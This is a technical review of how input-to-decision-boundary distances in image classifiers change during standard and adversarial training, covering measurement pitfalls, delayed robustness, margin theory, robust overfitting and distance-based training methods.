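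The remedy is to run a stronger pool of attacks on perhaps 200 inputs at a few checkpoints, such as an early, a middle and the last one. In the example, a pool that overestimates by 2% at both checkpoints gives 1.02 and 0.92, which correctly shows a fall. The ratio of the routine estimate to the pool's estimate grows from 1.03 to 1.27, so the routine attack has become worse. If the ratio stays constant, the trend is more credible, although both attacks could still be missing the same perturbations. The warning signs of a failing attack can appear partway through training, so they are also worth checking at each checkpoint.

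On small networks, a verifier can help establish whether the distance has changed. If it proves that no perturbation up to 0.95 changes the label at the early checkpoint, and an attack changes the label with a perturbation of size 0.92 at the late checkpoint, the distance must have fallen. Proving a rise requires a lower bound at the late checkpoint that exceeds the size of the perturbation the attack found at the early one. Mickisch and colleagues also recommended checking their DeepFool distances with stronger attacks or formal verification.

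Another test takes less computation and examines the point the attack found. At the closest boundary point under ℓ2, the gradient of the logit margin must point straight back towards the original input, because otherwise a nearby boundary point would be closer. Xu and colleagues counted a point as passing if the cosine of the angle between these two directions was above 0.8 and the logit margin was within 0.1 of zero. More than 90% of the points that FAB found for correctly classified images passed. Under ℓ∞, which needs a different test for each pixel, about 85% passed after 100 iterations. After only 20 iterations, one of the three conditions in the ℓ∞ test hardly ever held.

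The share of inputs that pass could warn of attack error at each checkpoint. However, the test is lenient, since on a flat boundary a cosine of 0.8 still allows an overestimate of 25%. The test also can't detect a closer boundary point elsewhere. A fixed limit of 0.1 on the logit margin can mean different things at different checkpoints, because the scale of the scores can change during training. Applying a limit to the one-step linear estimate instead avoids this problem.

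### False trends from batch normalisation

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each internal value and divides by a standard deviation. In training mode, these statistics come from the current batch of images. In evaluation mode, they are running averages collected during training. The same weights therefore give two different decision boundaries, and the training-mode boundary depends on which other images are in the batch.

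For example, a network might take one input value and change its label where the input equals the mean. If the running mean is 0.5, an input of 0.9 is 0.4 from the boundary in evaluation mode. If the current batch has a mean of 0.7, the distance in training mode is 0.2. If a script measured some checkpoints in one mode and some in the other, the measured distance would change for reasons unrelated to learning. Running an attack in training mode can also alter the network, because each forward pass updates the running averages.

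The remedy is to switch every checkpoint to evaluation mode, which also turns off dropout, the random removal of units during training. But the running averages need time to settle. With a common setting, the running mean starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch's mean. If the true mean is always 0.5, the running mean is 0.33 after ten batches and almost 0.5 after a hundred. Between those two points, the distance of the input at 0.9 falls from 0.57 to 0.40 even if the weights don't change. For early checkpoints, one can recompute the statistics from a fixed set of training images before measuring, and report the distances with and without this step.

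Another option is to replace batch normalisation, though this changes the network under study. Xu and colleagues used group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and so works the same way in training and evaluation modes. In their tests of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 53.2% with batch normalisation and 46.3% with group normalisation. Some of this gap may be due to other settings, since the first network trained for 200 epochs and the second for 100. For a study of an existing batch-normalised network, using evaluation mode is better.

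### Paired intervals and repeated runs

Measuring the same inputs at each checkpoint makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose the distances have a standard deviation of 0.5 across inputs, while the changes in each input's distance between two checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.1. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the mean is about ±0.044 with 1,000 new inputs at each checkpoint, but ±0.006 with the same 1,000 inputs, which is narrow enough to detect a real change of 0.02.

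For a median or a low percentile, one can compute the interval by resampling the inputs many times, keeping all measurements of each input together. Training and test inputs need separate intervals. Reporting the share of inputs that moved closer to the boundary also helps, because a mean change near zero can result from large changes in opposite directions.

Such an interval describes only one trained network. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that perturbing a network's weights by 0.01% of their size at the start of training led to a very different final network, as measured by how much the loss rises between the two sets of final weights. Networks became steadily less sensitive to these perturbations as training went on. The experiment did not measure distances to the decision boundary, but Le and Cao found large differences in certified robustness between seeds, which suggests that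 distances can vary too.

The interval for a claim about a training method should therefore come from the variation between runs with different seeds, all measured on the same panel. If the mean distance changes by −0.10, −0.12, −0.05, −0.11 and −0.07 in five runs, the average change is −0.09, with a 95% interval from about −0.13 to −0.05. Treating the five runs as 5,000 independent inputs would make the interval far too narrow. Measuring five runs takes 20 million passes.

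### A template for the report

The entries in the second column are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Panel | 500 training and 500 test images, chosen with seed 0 before training, without crops or flips |
| Checkpoints | 20 checkpoints from epoch 0 to epoch 100, with the full list |
| Distance | ℓ2, measured against the true label, with misclassified inputs at zero |
| Attack | FMN, 100 steps, one restart, seeds 1 and 2 |
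| Warm starts | From epoch 2, with 30 steps; fresh starts for 200 inputs at every checkpoint |
| Network mode | Evaluation mode, with batch statistics recomputed up to epoch 1 |
| Fixed group | 640 inputs correct at every checkpoint from epoch 5; 35 others correct at epoch 5 but misclassified later |
| Distribution | Median and 5th percentile at each checkpoint, for the fixed group and for the whole panel |
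| Changes | Median change per input, with a paired 95% interval, and the share of inputs that moved closer |
| Attack check | Routine estimate divided by the stronger pool's estimate: 1.03, 1.04 and 1.04 at epochs 1, 20 and 100 |
| Failed searches | Number of censored inputs at each checkpoint |
| Training runs | Five seeds, with a curve for each |

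## How the distances change during standard training

In experiments by Mickisch and colleagues, the average distance from an image to the decision boundary jumped in the first epoch of standard training and then fell. Researchers who trained networks for much longer found that robustness can also rise, long after a network has fitted its training data. Both findings may be right, because most of these researchers counted the images that a network still classified correctly under attacks of a fixed maximum size, rather than measuring distance.

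### The first 40 epochs

Mickisch and colleagues trained small convolutional and fully connected networks with the cross-entropy loss on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After every epoch, they ran DeepFool on training and test images and recorded the average ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances to a change in the predicted label.

Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. After one epoch, the average distance jumped to its peak under both norms. It then fell, steeply at first and more slowly later, while accuracy rose. The plots for clothing end at epoch 40, but Mickisch and colleagues report that the pattern continued with longer training. A fully connected network for digits quickly reached almost zero error, but its average ℓ2 distance still shrank slightly afterwards. Distances did not differ significantly between training and test images. The averages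 appear only as curves, so the exact size of the fall is hard to state.

Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and both groups moved closer as training went on. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss causes this by penalising mistakes, which pushes the boundary towards the misclassified images. Most of the images that the network got wrong in one epoch had also been wrong in the epoch before, so the falling average distance for this group mostly describes the same images.

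They also trained networks of the same design on batches in which PGD examples replaced half the images. The average distance again jumped in the first epoch. On clothing images, it began to fall later, and fell much less, than with standard training. On digits, the average ℓ∞ distance rose steadily, and the average ℓ2 distance was nearly twice as large as with standard training. Misclassified images still moved closer to the boundary, while correctly classified ones stayed at the same distance or moved away.

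Mickisch and colleagues use this comparison to reject the explanation that the distances fall because the networks are too small to combine high accuracy with long distances. The argument is most convincing for digits, where the adversarially trained network also had almost no errors. They also reject overfitting, because the test error was still falling while the distances shrank, but they do not identify the cause.

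### Could the fall be a measurement error?

DeepFool's distances are upper bounds on the true minimum distances, so the average could also have fallen because the overestimates shrank. The average fell under both norms and on several networks, which makes a coincidence less likely. But all the measurements come from DeepFool, so they could share an error.

The comparison with adversarial training is even more vulnerable to this problem. On the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, DeepFool's median ℓ2 distance was almost three times the best available estimate. An error that large could by itself produce a twofold difference between two networks. The direction of the difference is more credible, because Bosman and colleagues used a verifier to prove that adversarial training increases ℓ∞ distances on small digit networks.

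DeepFool also fails on some images. For these, Mickisch and colleagues kept adding Gaussian noise and rerunning DeepFool until it succeeded. They don't say whether the recorded distance includes the noise. If it does, it may be too long, since noise of length 1 at right angles to a DeepFool perturbation of length 1 gives a total length of 1.41. If it doesn't, the distance is measured from the noisy image and could even be shorter than the original image's minimum distance. In both cases, a change in the number of failures from epoch to epoch would affect the trend.

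Images that change from misclassified to correct can account for only a small part of the fall. Suppose 80% of the images are classified correctly and lie 1.0 from the decision boundary, while 20% are misclassified and lie 0.3 from it, so the average distance is 0.86. If the boundary moves just past half of the misclassified images, they become correct, their distance drops to almost zero, and the average falls to 0.83. For the average to fall much further, the boundary must also move closer to other images.

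The abstract lists CIFAR-10 among the data sets that show the fall, but a closing note defers the CIFAR-10 results and the description of the networks to a later version. The published curves therefore cover only small greyscale images.

### Robustness that appears late

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained several networks for 100,000 steps or more and attacked test images during training. A network "groks" when it starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. They found a similar delay in how well networks handle adversarial examples, and they call this delayed robustness.

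Humayun and colleagues trained a four-layer fully connected network on only 1,000 images of digits, in batches of 200. It began to resist PGD about 10,000 steps (2,000 epochs) into a 100,000-step run. A ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, also began to resist PGD on CIFAR-10 after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps its robust accuracy almost equalled its ordinary test accuracy. They tried batch sizes from 64 to 512 for this network, so 200,000 steps could be anywhere from 256 to 2,048 epochs.

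They used PGD at six ℓ∞ budgets from 0.03 to 0.20, with steps of 0.0156. PGD took 100 steps on digits and ten on the other data. Ten steps add up to 0.156, so PGD cannot reach the edge of the two largest budgets, 0.16 and 0.20, if it starts at the original image. The robust accuracies at those budgets may therefore be too high for the other data.

A more serious concern is that scores keep growing during long training. With the usual cross-entropy loss, larger scores weaken PGD's gradients, so PGD can fail more often even if the boundary has not moved. The ResNet-18's result is also surprisingly good for a network with standard training, since even the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench in 2021 had a robust accuracy of only about two-thirds at 8/255 (0.031). However, Humayun and colleagues found that robust accuracy under AutoAttack also rose during late generalisation, so growing scores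 are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack on more kinds of network. Growing scores are less likely to distort AutoAttack's results, although they ran its gradient-free attack only on the image networks. They used fewer steps than the standard version, with ten instead of 100 for self-adjusting PGD. For text models, they perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text, and counted correct predictions of the next piece.

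| Study | Network and data | Attack | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humayun and colleagues | Fully connected, 1,000 digits | PGD, 100 steps | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Humayun and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 10 steps | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Fahradyan and colleagues | Fully connected with shortcut connections, digits | AutoAttack | 0.03 |
| Fahradyan and colleagues | ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0.0025 |
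| Fahradyan and colleagues | Small GPT, Shakespeare's text | AutoAttack on embeddings | 0.01 |
| Fahradyan and colleagues | Pythia 160M, a language model, on a large text collection | AutoAttack on embeddings | 0.001 |

Robust accuracy rose during training in every case. On the image networks and the small GPT, it began to rise long after training and test accuracy had levelled off. On the larger Pythia 1.4B, it rose relatively early, which Fahradyan and colleagues attribute to the much larger amount of training data.

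These budgets are very small. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.0025 is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel and a twelfth of the smallest budget that Humayun and colleagues used. The AutoAttack results therefore support a late rise in robustness but don't confirm that it occurs at a budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Budgets for embeddings are on a different scale, so they can't be compared with budgets for pixels. The rise can also be modest. In a later test of Pythia 160M, only 6.6% of the model's predictions stayed the same under attack.

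Humayun and colleagues found that delayed robustness appeared earlier with larger batches, wider or deeper networks and more training images, and later when the network had to memorise random labels. With batch normalisation, which many image networks use, it did not appear or came much later. Fahradyan and colleagues still saw it with layer normalisation, which transformers use instead.

All these studies used fixed budgets, so they can't show the full distribution of distances. Humayun and colleagues measured six points on the robustness curve, and Fahradyan and colleagues measured one point per network. Neither study shows which images moved away from the boundary, or whether the most robust images moved closer to it.

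### Larger margins with very long training

Theory also gives a reason to expect some improvement late in training. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies every score by cᴸ. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Since larger weights alone raise the logit margin without moving the boundary, Lyu and Li use a normalised margin:

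normalised margin = (smallest logit margin of any training image) / ‖θ‖ᴸ,

where ‖θ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of all the weights together. They prove that, once the training loss is low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy, a smoothed version of this quantity never decreases. It approaches the normalised margin itself as training continues. The proof covers gradient descent on smooth networks and, for ReLU networks, an idealised version with infinitely small steps.

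The normalised margin is a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance. In a fully connected ReLU network with two classes and one score, a change of size r in the input changes the score by at most r times the product of the layers' norms. Each layer's norm is at most ‖θ‖, so the product over all L layers is at most ‖θ‖ᴸ. The predicted label therefore cannot change until r reaches the logit margin divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ, and this ratio is at least the normalised margin.

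Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on digits for 10,000 epochs. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin kept growing but reached only about 0.00018. With a learning rate that increased as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. They also report noticeably larger ℓ2 distances for both training and test images.

The lower limit is far too small to explain that improvement by itself. Even if it applied directly to a convolutional network, it would guarantee a distance of only 0.0012, whereas Tramèr and colleagues measured an average of 1.64 along one direction on a digit network. Progress also slows, because the scores grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 10,000 to 100 million steps only doubles that logarithm.

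### Why training can shorten the average distance

The normalised margin is the smallest logit margin of any training image, divided by the size of the weights rather than by how fast the score changes with the input. It can therefore rise while the average distance falls.

*Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) attributes short distances to the combination of cross-entropy loss and low-rank features, meaning that the training data vary in only some of the available directions. A hypothetical linear classifier shows how these two conditions can shorten the distances. It is trained on one point per class, (3, 1) in the positive class and (1, 1) in the negative. The second value is the same for both points, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

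The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and a positive score gives the positive label. w₁, w₂ and b start at zero, and gradient descent minimises the cross-entropy loss. Lyu and Li cite earlier proofs that, on separable data, this kind of training approaches the direction with the largest margin relative to the size of the weights. Here b counts as a weight. The table scales the weights so that w₁ = 1 and measures ℓ2 distance against the predicted label.

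| Moment in training | w₂ and b | Distance of (3, 1) | Distance of (1, 1) | Average distance | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first step | 0 and 0 | 3 | 1 (misclassified) | 2 | −1 |
| Boundary reaches (1, 1) | −0.5 and −0.5 | 1.79 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Limit of long training | −1 and −1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The average distance falls from 2 to 0.71 while accuracy rises from 50% to 100% and the normalised margin rises from −1 to 0.58. The distance falls partly because the boundary has to move towards the misclassified point and past it, and partly because the boundary tilts. The boundary separates the points symmetrically only if w₂ + b = −2. Setting both to −1 adds 2 to the squared size of the weights, whereas b = −2 alone would add 4. Training therefore puts weight on the second value, which is useless for classification because it never varies in the data,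 but which an attacker can change. Without this tilt, both points would end at a distance of 1.

The border pixels of digit images, which Mouton and colleagues discuss, are a real example of such a useless value. To avoid this weakness, Nar and colleagues propose differential training, whose loss depends on differences between the features of points from opposite classes. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, this method greatly reduced the share of training and test images for which they could find an adversarial example. But failed attacks do not prove that the distances grew, especially when the loss can change the scale of the scores.

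Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) reached a stronger conclusion for deeper networks in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. Lyu and Li show that training leads towards networks that satisfy certain first-order conditions for the largest normalised margin. In the settings that Vardi and colleagues study, every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies these conditions is vulnerable to small ℓ2 perturbations, although robust networks that classify the same training data correctly exist. Maximising the margin relative to the weights can therefore lead to short distances even when longer ones are possible.

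These arguments fit the short distances that Mickisch and colleagues measured at the end of training. The argument that the boundary moves towards misclassified images also fits the fall in distances during training and the short distances of those images. Neither argument explains why robust accuracy would rise thousands of epochs later.

### What could cause the late rise

Humayun and colleagues attribute the late rise to the movement of the network's linear regions, the pieces of the input space within which no unit switches on or off. To estimate how many regions lie near an image, they usually take a short step both ways along each of 25 perpendicular directions and pass the resulting 50 points through the network. The local complexity is the number of units, across all layers, that are on for some of these points and off for others.

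In most of Humayun and colleagues' experiments, local complexity fell, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the places where units switch moved away from the images and gathered near the decision boundary. The researchers call this region migration, and it always began before robust accuracy rose. They also argue that batch normalisation keeps the switching places close to the training data, which would explain why delayed robustness disappears when batch normalisation is used. They have no theory for why the migration happens so late.

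Low local complexity does not guarantee a long distance to the decision boundary. A linear classifier has only one region, so its local complexity is zero everywhere, but an input can still lie right next to the boundary. Large regions make the linear distance formula accurate over a wider area, but the distance still depends on the logit margin and the gradient.

Fahradyan and colleagues link region migration to massive activations, a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. A unit with weights w and bias b switches at the boundary w·x + b = 0, and the distance from an internal input x to that boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. With w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the distance is 1.4. If the first value of x grows to 1,000, the distance becomes 600.8. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that one large enough value keeps x far from every switching boundary in a layer if it dominates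 the other values and every unit gives it enough weight. Shortcut connections carry the large value to later layers.

To test the link, they set the largest activations of trained models to zero and measured the share of predictions, correct or not, that an attack left unchanged.

| Model and values set to zero | Accuracy, before and after | Unchanged predictions, before and after | Local complexity, before and after |
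|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, 4 values | 71.9%, 59.4% | 39.8%, 21.9% | 47.6, 62.0 |
| Small GPT, 4 values | 63.5%, 26.0% | 59.4%, 2.0% | 11.7, 43.1 |
| Pythia 160M, 6 values | 41.2%, 21.1% | 6.6%, 1.0% | 2,483, 3,256 |

Setting the same number of randomly chosen activations to zero changed little. This shows that the large values matter, but it is a weak control, because removing a small value hardly disturbs a network. The drop in accuracy suggests that removing the large values damaged the models in general, which could also make their predictions easier to change. Earlier work cited by Fahradyan and colleagues found that setting massive activations to their average value barely affects performance. Repeating the attack with that replacement would help distinguish a loss of robustness from general damage.

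Shrinking weights offer another explanation for some of the networks. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, consider a network that has fitted its training data exactly with the squared-error loss. They show that the average squared gradient of its outputs with respect to the input is at most

‖W‖² × S / (smallest squared norm of any training input),

where ‖W‖ is the norm of the weights and S is the sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards when the weights change. Both fell during their training runs.

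With squared error, the target output is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the logit margin stays at 1 once the network has fitted the data. The one-step linear estimate of the distance then grows as the gradient shrinks. This could explain the late rise on the digit networks of Fahradyan and colleagues, which they trained with squared error and weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. But Humayun and colleagues found that stronger weight decay delayed robustness on digits, whereas under this explanation the rise would probably come earlier. The explanation also doesn't apply to the CIFAR-10 networks that became more robust without weight decay. The growing normalised margin fits these networks better, although Lyu and Li's proofs don't cover Adam, the training algorithm in these experiments.

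### Random perturbations give a different trend

A network can become more robust to random noise while its minimum distances shrink. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) trained a VGG16 convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs and found that its robustness score rose with the number of epochs. An image's score is the probability that a random ℓ∞ perturbation of up to ε = 0.04 does not cause a confident misclassification, meaning one where the network assigns the changed label a confidence of at least 60%.

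The method estimates this probability by applying 1,000 random perturbations and recording the highest confidence in any other label each time. It then fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary. For one image, the confidences had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.60 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a score of about 96%. If the values don't fit a normal distribution even after transformation, the method returns no score, which happened for nearly 10% of the images in a comparison of classes.

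The average score in that comparison was about 98.4%. That score isn't evidence of long minimum distances, because the standard network Risse and colleagues tested had 0% robust accuracy at the smaller budget of 8/255.

A linear classifier shows why the two measurements can differ so much. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and weights of equal magnitude. The worst perturbation of size ε then changes the score by 96 times the standard deviation of the change caused by uniform random noise of the same size. If an image is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.004 from the decision boundary, random noise with ε = 0.04 must change the score by 9.6 standard deviations to alter the label. If the distance falls to 0.002, the noise must still change the score by 4.8 standard deviations, so it almost never alters the label.

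In this example, only images within about 0.001 of the boundary are at much risk from the noise. A rising score could therefore mean that fewer images lie very close to the boundary, even if the average distance is falling. This would fit with what Mickisch and colleagues observed, that misclassified images lie closest to the boundary, because there are fewer misclassified images as accuracy rises. The confidence threshold complicates the comparison, because an untrained network that gave all ten classes nearly equal confidence would score 100%.

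Tan and Huang also found that robustness to random noise improved late in training. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to the training inputs and measured how much the outputs changed. For a digit network and a small transformer that learned modular addition, the change shrank after training accuracy had reached 100%. As with Levy and Katz's score, the change can shrink without any increase in the minimum distances.

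### How far the findings fit together

The phase of training explains part of the disagreement. During the first epoch, the average distance rises sharply as the network leaves its random starting point. Then, while the network is still correcting mistakes, the boundary moves towards the images and the average falls. Local complexity rises in roughly the same period, although no one has measured both quantities in the same run. Much later, the smallest margins grow and more images are still classified correctly after an attack with a small budget.

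The average distance does not have to rise in this last phase. In the two-point example, robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 rises from 50% to 100% between the first step and the limit of long training, while the average distance falls by almost two-thirds. The late results of Humayun and colleagues and of Fahradyan and colleagues could describe the most fragile images, while the average of Mickisch and colleagues also depends on the most robust ones. But the late rise that Humayun and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 is too large for this explanation, because if almost every correctly classified image has moved beyond 0.03, the typical distance has probably risen too.

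The results for digits are the hardest to reconcile. With 60,000 training images and batches of 200, 40 epochs take 12,000 steps. The digit network of Humayun and colleagues began to resist PGD after 10,000 steps. They trained it on only 1,000 images and found that robustness appears earlier with more data. A digit network with nearly zero error should therefore have begun to grow more robust within 40 epochs, but Mickisch and colleagues saw its average distance fall slightly. Their batch size is unknown, and they used cross-entropy, whereas Fahradyan and colleagues used squared error for digits, which they say follows Humayun and colleagues. The loss could explain the difference, but so could DeepFool's errors or a change limited to the most fragile images.

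Neither study of delayed robustness measured the distribution of distances. A direct test would be to train the same digit network for 100,000 steps without batch normalisation, once with squared error and once with cross-entropy, and run a strong minimum-norm attack on the same set of images at each checkpoint. If the 5th percentile rises while the mean falls, both sets of findings can be right. If distances increase across the whole distribution with squared error but not with cross-entropy, the choice of loss explains the conflict.

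## How the distances change during adversarial training

Mickisch and colleagues found that adversarial training led to longer average distances than standard training in the small networks they studied. The average can rise even if some images end up closer to the boundary. Each update changes the weights to lower the loss on a batch of perturbed images, and the same change can move the boundary away from one image and towards another. Xu and colleagues derived a formula for how fast the boundary moves relative to a single image, and used it to show that the boundary moves closer to many fragile images even in updates computed on those images.

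### The speed of the boundary

Let d be an image's distance, x̂ its nearest boundary point and m the logit margin of its true label. Suppose the weights θ change continuously at rate θ′, which for gradient descent is minus the gradient of the training loss. The speed of the boundary is the rate at which d changes:

speed = d′ = ∇θ m(x̂) · θ′ / ‖∇ₓ m(x̂)‖q.

A positive speed means the network is becoming more robust at this image. The numerator is the rate at which the update raises the margin at the boundary point. Dividing by the dual norm of the input gradient converts this change in score into a distance.

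The margin at x̂ stays at zero as the boundary moves, so ∇ₓm · x̂′ + ∇θm · θ′ = 0. Because x̂ is the nearest boundary point, the first term equals −‖∇ₓm‖q · d′, which gives the formula.

The linear classifier from the first section shows why the formula uses the boundary point. It has w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and the input is (3, 2). The input's ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 2.4, and the nearest boundary point is (1.56, 0.08). The table shows three invented updates.

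| Rate of change of (w₁, w₂, b) | Change in score at the input | Change in score at the boundary point | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1.56 | 0.31 |
| (3, 4, −5) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −2) | 1 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

The second update only rescales the scores, so the boundary doesn't move. The third update raises the score at the input but moves the boundary closer to the input.

Xu and colleagues prove the formula for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, including ℓ∞, as long as the margin is differentiable at x̂. It also holds if x̂ is only the closest boundary point in its neighbourhood, but then it gives only the speed of the boundary near x̂. Their definition of distance doesn't include the limits on pixel values, so the formula can be wrong when those limits restrict the perturbation.

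### One update at two moments

Xu and colleagues measured the speed on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with group normalisation, starting from two partly trained networks. The network with standard training had 85% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The network with adversarial training had 75% accuracy and 42% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

Xu and colleagues then gave each network one update of adversarial training, using 10-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For every correctly classified image in the batch, they searched for the nearest boundary point with 100 iterations of FAB and kept only points that passed their optimality checks. Among images within 8/255 of the boundary, 28.8% had a negative speed on the first network and 29.4% on the second, meaning the boundary was moving toward them.

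An update lowers the total loss of a batch, so it can make some images less robust as long as others gain enough. But the measurements cover only one batch at two moments, so they don't show how an image's distance changes over the course of training. The percentages show how many images moved closer to the boundary but not how far they moved, and the plots rescale the speeds so that the largest is 1. An image can also regain the distance it loses in a single update. If it loses distance in 29 of 100 updates and gains the same amount in each of the other 71, it ends up further from the boundary by 42 times that amount.

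An appendix tracks the share of negative speeds over a full run of adversarial training, starting at the tenth epoch. The share fell over time but never reached zero, so the conflict isn't limited to the two starting networks. But each value comes from the current training batch, so the curve can't show whether the same images keep losing distance. Measuring the same set of images at successive checkpoints would show this.

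### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, a network can become less robust on new images while it continues to improve on its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on every data set they tried. The table shows some of their results on test images under PGD, with error rates converted to accuracies. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

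| Data and budget | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training | Ordinary accuracy, best checkpoint | Ordinary accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
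| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Ordinary accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, except on ImageNet, so someone watching only ordinary accuracy would have missed the problem. The ImageNet figures come from further training a published network and vary a lot from epoch to epoch.

On CIFAR-10, the learning rate dropped after epochs 100 and 150 of a 200-epoch run. Robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first drop and then declined. Smoother schedules led to the same decline from a lower peak. Wider networks were more robust but still lost robustness late in training.

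Stopping early was the most effective simple remedy. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on them. For a ResNet-18, that checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set itself. Weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping when training ran to the end. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, was clearly better, at 59.8%.

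Early stopping also changed the comparison between training methods. Plain adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 57.7% at its best checkpoint, compared with 56.6% for TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's outputs for the original and the perturbed image. Both results used the same network design and the same attack. TRADES had seemed a clear advance over plain adversarial training, but its result came from an early checkpoint.

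Robust accuracy at one ε can't show how the distances changed. Suppose robust accuracy at 8/255 falls by eight points. The distances for eight per cent of the images could have fallen from 8.5/255 to 7.5/255, which hardly matters, or to 1/255, which matters a great deal. Robust accuracy at 4/255 would distinguish the two cases. Separate distributions for training and test images would also show whether training distances keep growing while test distances shrink, or whether the test distances only spread out.

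Rice and colleagues measured error rates, not distances. In the full training run of Xu and colleagues, robust accuracy on test images fell behind robust accuracy on training images, while the share of fragile training images whose distances were shrinking went down. Xu and colleagues don't establish how the two trends are connected. The speed formula also works for images outside the batch, so one could compute the speed for held-out images under each training update. If the share of held-out images with negative speeds rises after the learning rate drops, the overfitting starts at that point.

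### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training needs less compute with FGSM, which takes one step where PGD takes ten. But the network may learn to resist only that single-step attack. Its accuracy under FGSM then remains high while its accuracy under PGD collapses. This failure is known as catastrophic overfitting, and Rice and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Wong, Rice and Kolter, *Fast is better than free*, with identifying it.

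A single long step can jump over a nearby region where the label is different, as in the earlier one-pixel example. A network can lower its FGSM training loss by bending the boundary so that the FGSM step jumps over such regions.

Catastrophic overfitting affects the training images too, so running PGD on a training batch reveals it, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images, even under the attack used in training. The two can occur separately. When Rice and colleagues used FGSM steps of 10/255 in a long CIFAR-10 run, the network eventually overfitted catastrophically. Steps of 7/255 prevented this, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% at the best checkpoint to 40.2% at the end.

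Catastrophic overfitting should shorten the distances for both training and test images, probably within a few updates. Rice and colleagues did not measure this either. Measuring it requires an attack with many steps, because the one-step linear estimate relies on the same gradient as FGSM and could give long distances just as the network loses its robustness. Frequent checkpoints around the collapse would show whether the distances shrink for all images at once or for the most fragile ones first.

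### Training to lengthen the distances

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same ε for every image, regardless of its distance from the boundary. In the linear example, where the ℓ2 distance is 2.4, an attack with ε = 1 lowers the score from 12 to 7. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score is then only 0.0009, so the image has hardly any influence on the weights. With ε = 4, the score falls to −8 and the slope is nearly 1. Under a fixed ε, images whose distance is well below ε therefore influence the weights much more than images whose distance is well above it.

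Ding and colleagues designed MMA training to work on the distances themselves. It minimises

sum over correctly classified images of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β × sum over misclassified images of L(x, y).

The first sum rewards longer distances up to the limit d_max, beyond which an image no longer contributes to the sum. The second is an ordinary classification loss, and β sets the balance between them.

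Lowering the first sum requires knowing how d depends on the weights. Ding and colleagues show that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient of d is proportional to the gradient of the loss at the nearest boundary point. MMA therefore uses the search described earlier to move each correctly classified image to the boundary, and trains the network to classify the moved image correctly. Ding and colleagues also show that ordinary adversarial training raises a lower bound on the distance when ε is smaller than the distance, and an upper bound when ε is larger.

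Xu and colleagues point out that MMA treats the factor of proportionality as a constant, so it doesn't follow the true gradient of the distance. The speed formula supplies that factor, which is 1/‖∇ₓm(x̂)‖q. Their own method, DyART (dynamics-aware robust training), includes it and minimises the classification loss plus a cost for each short distance:

cost(d) = exp(−αd)/α for d < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

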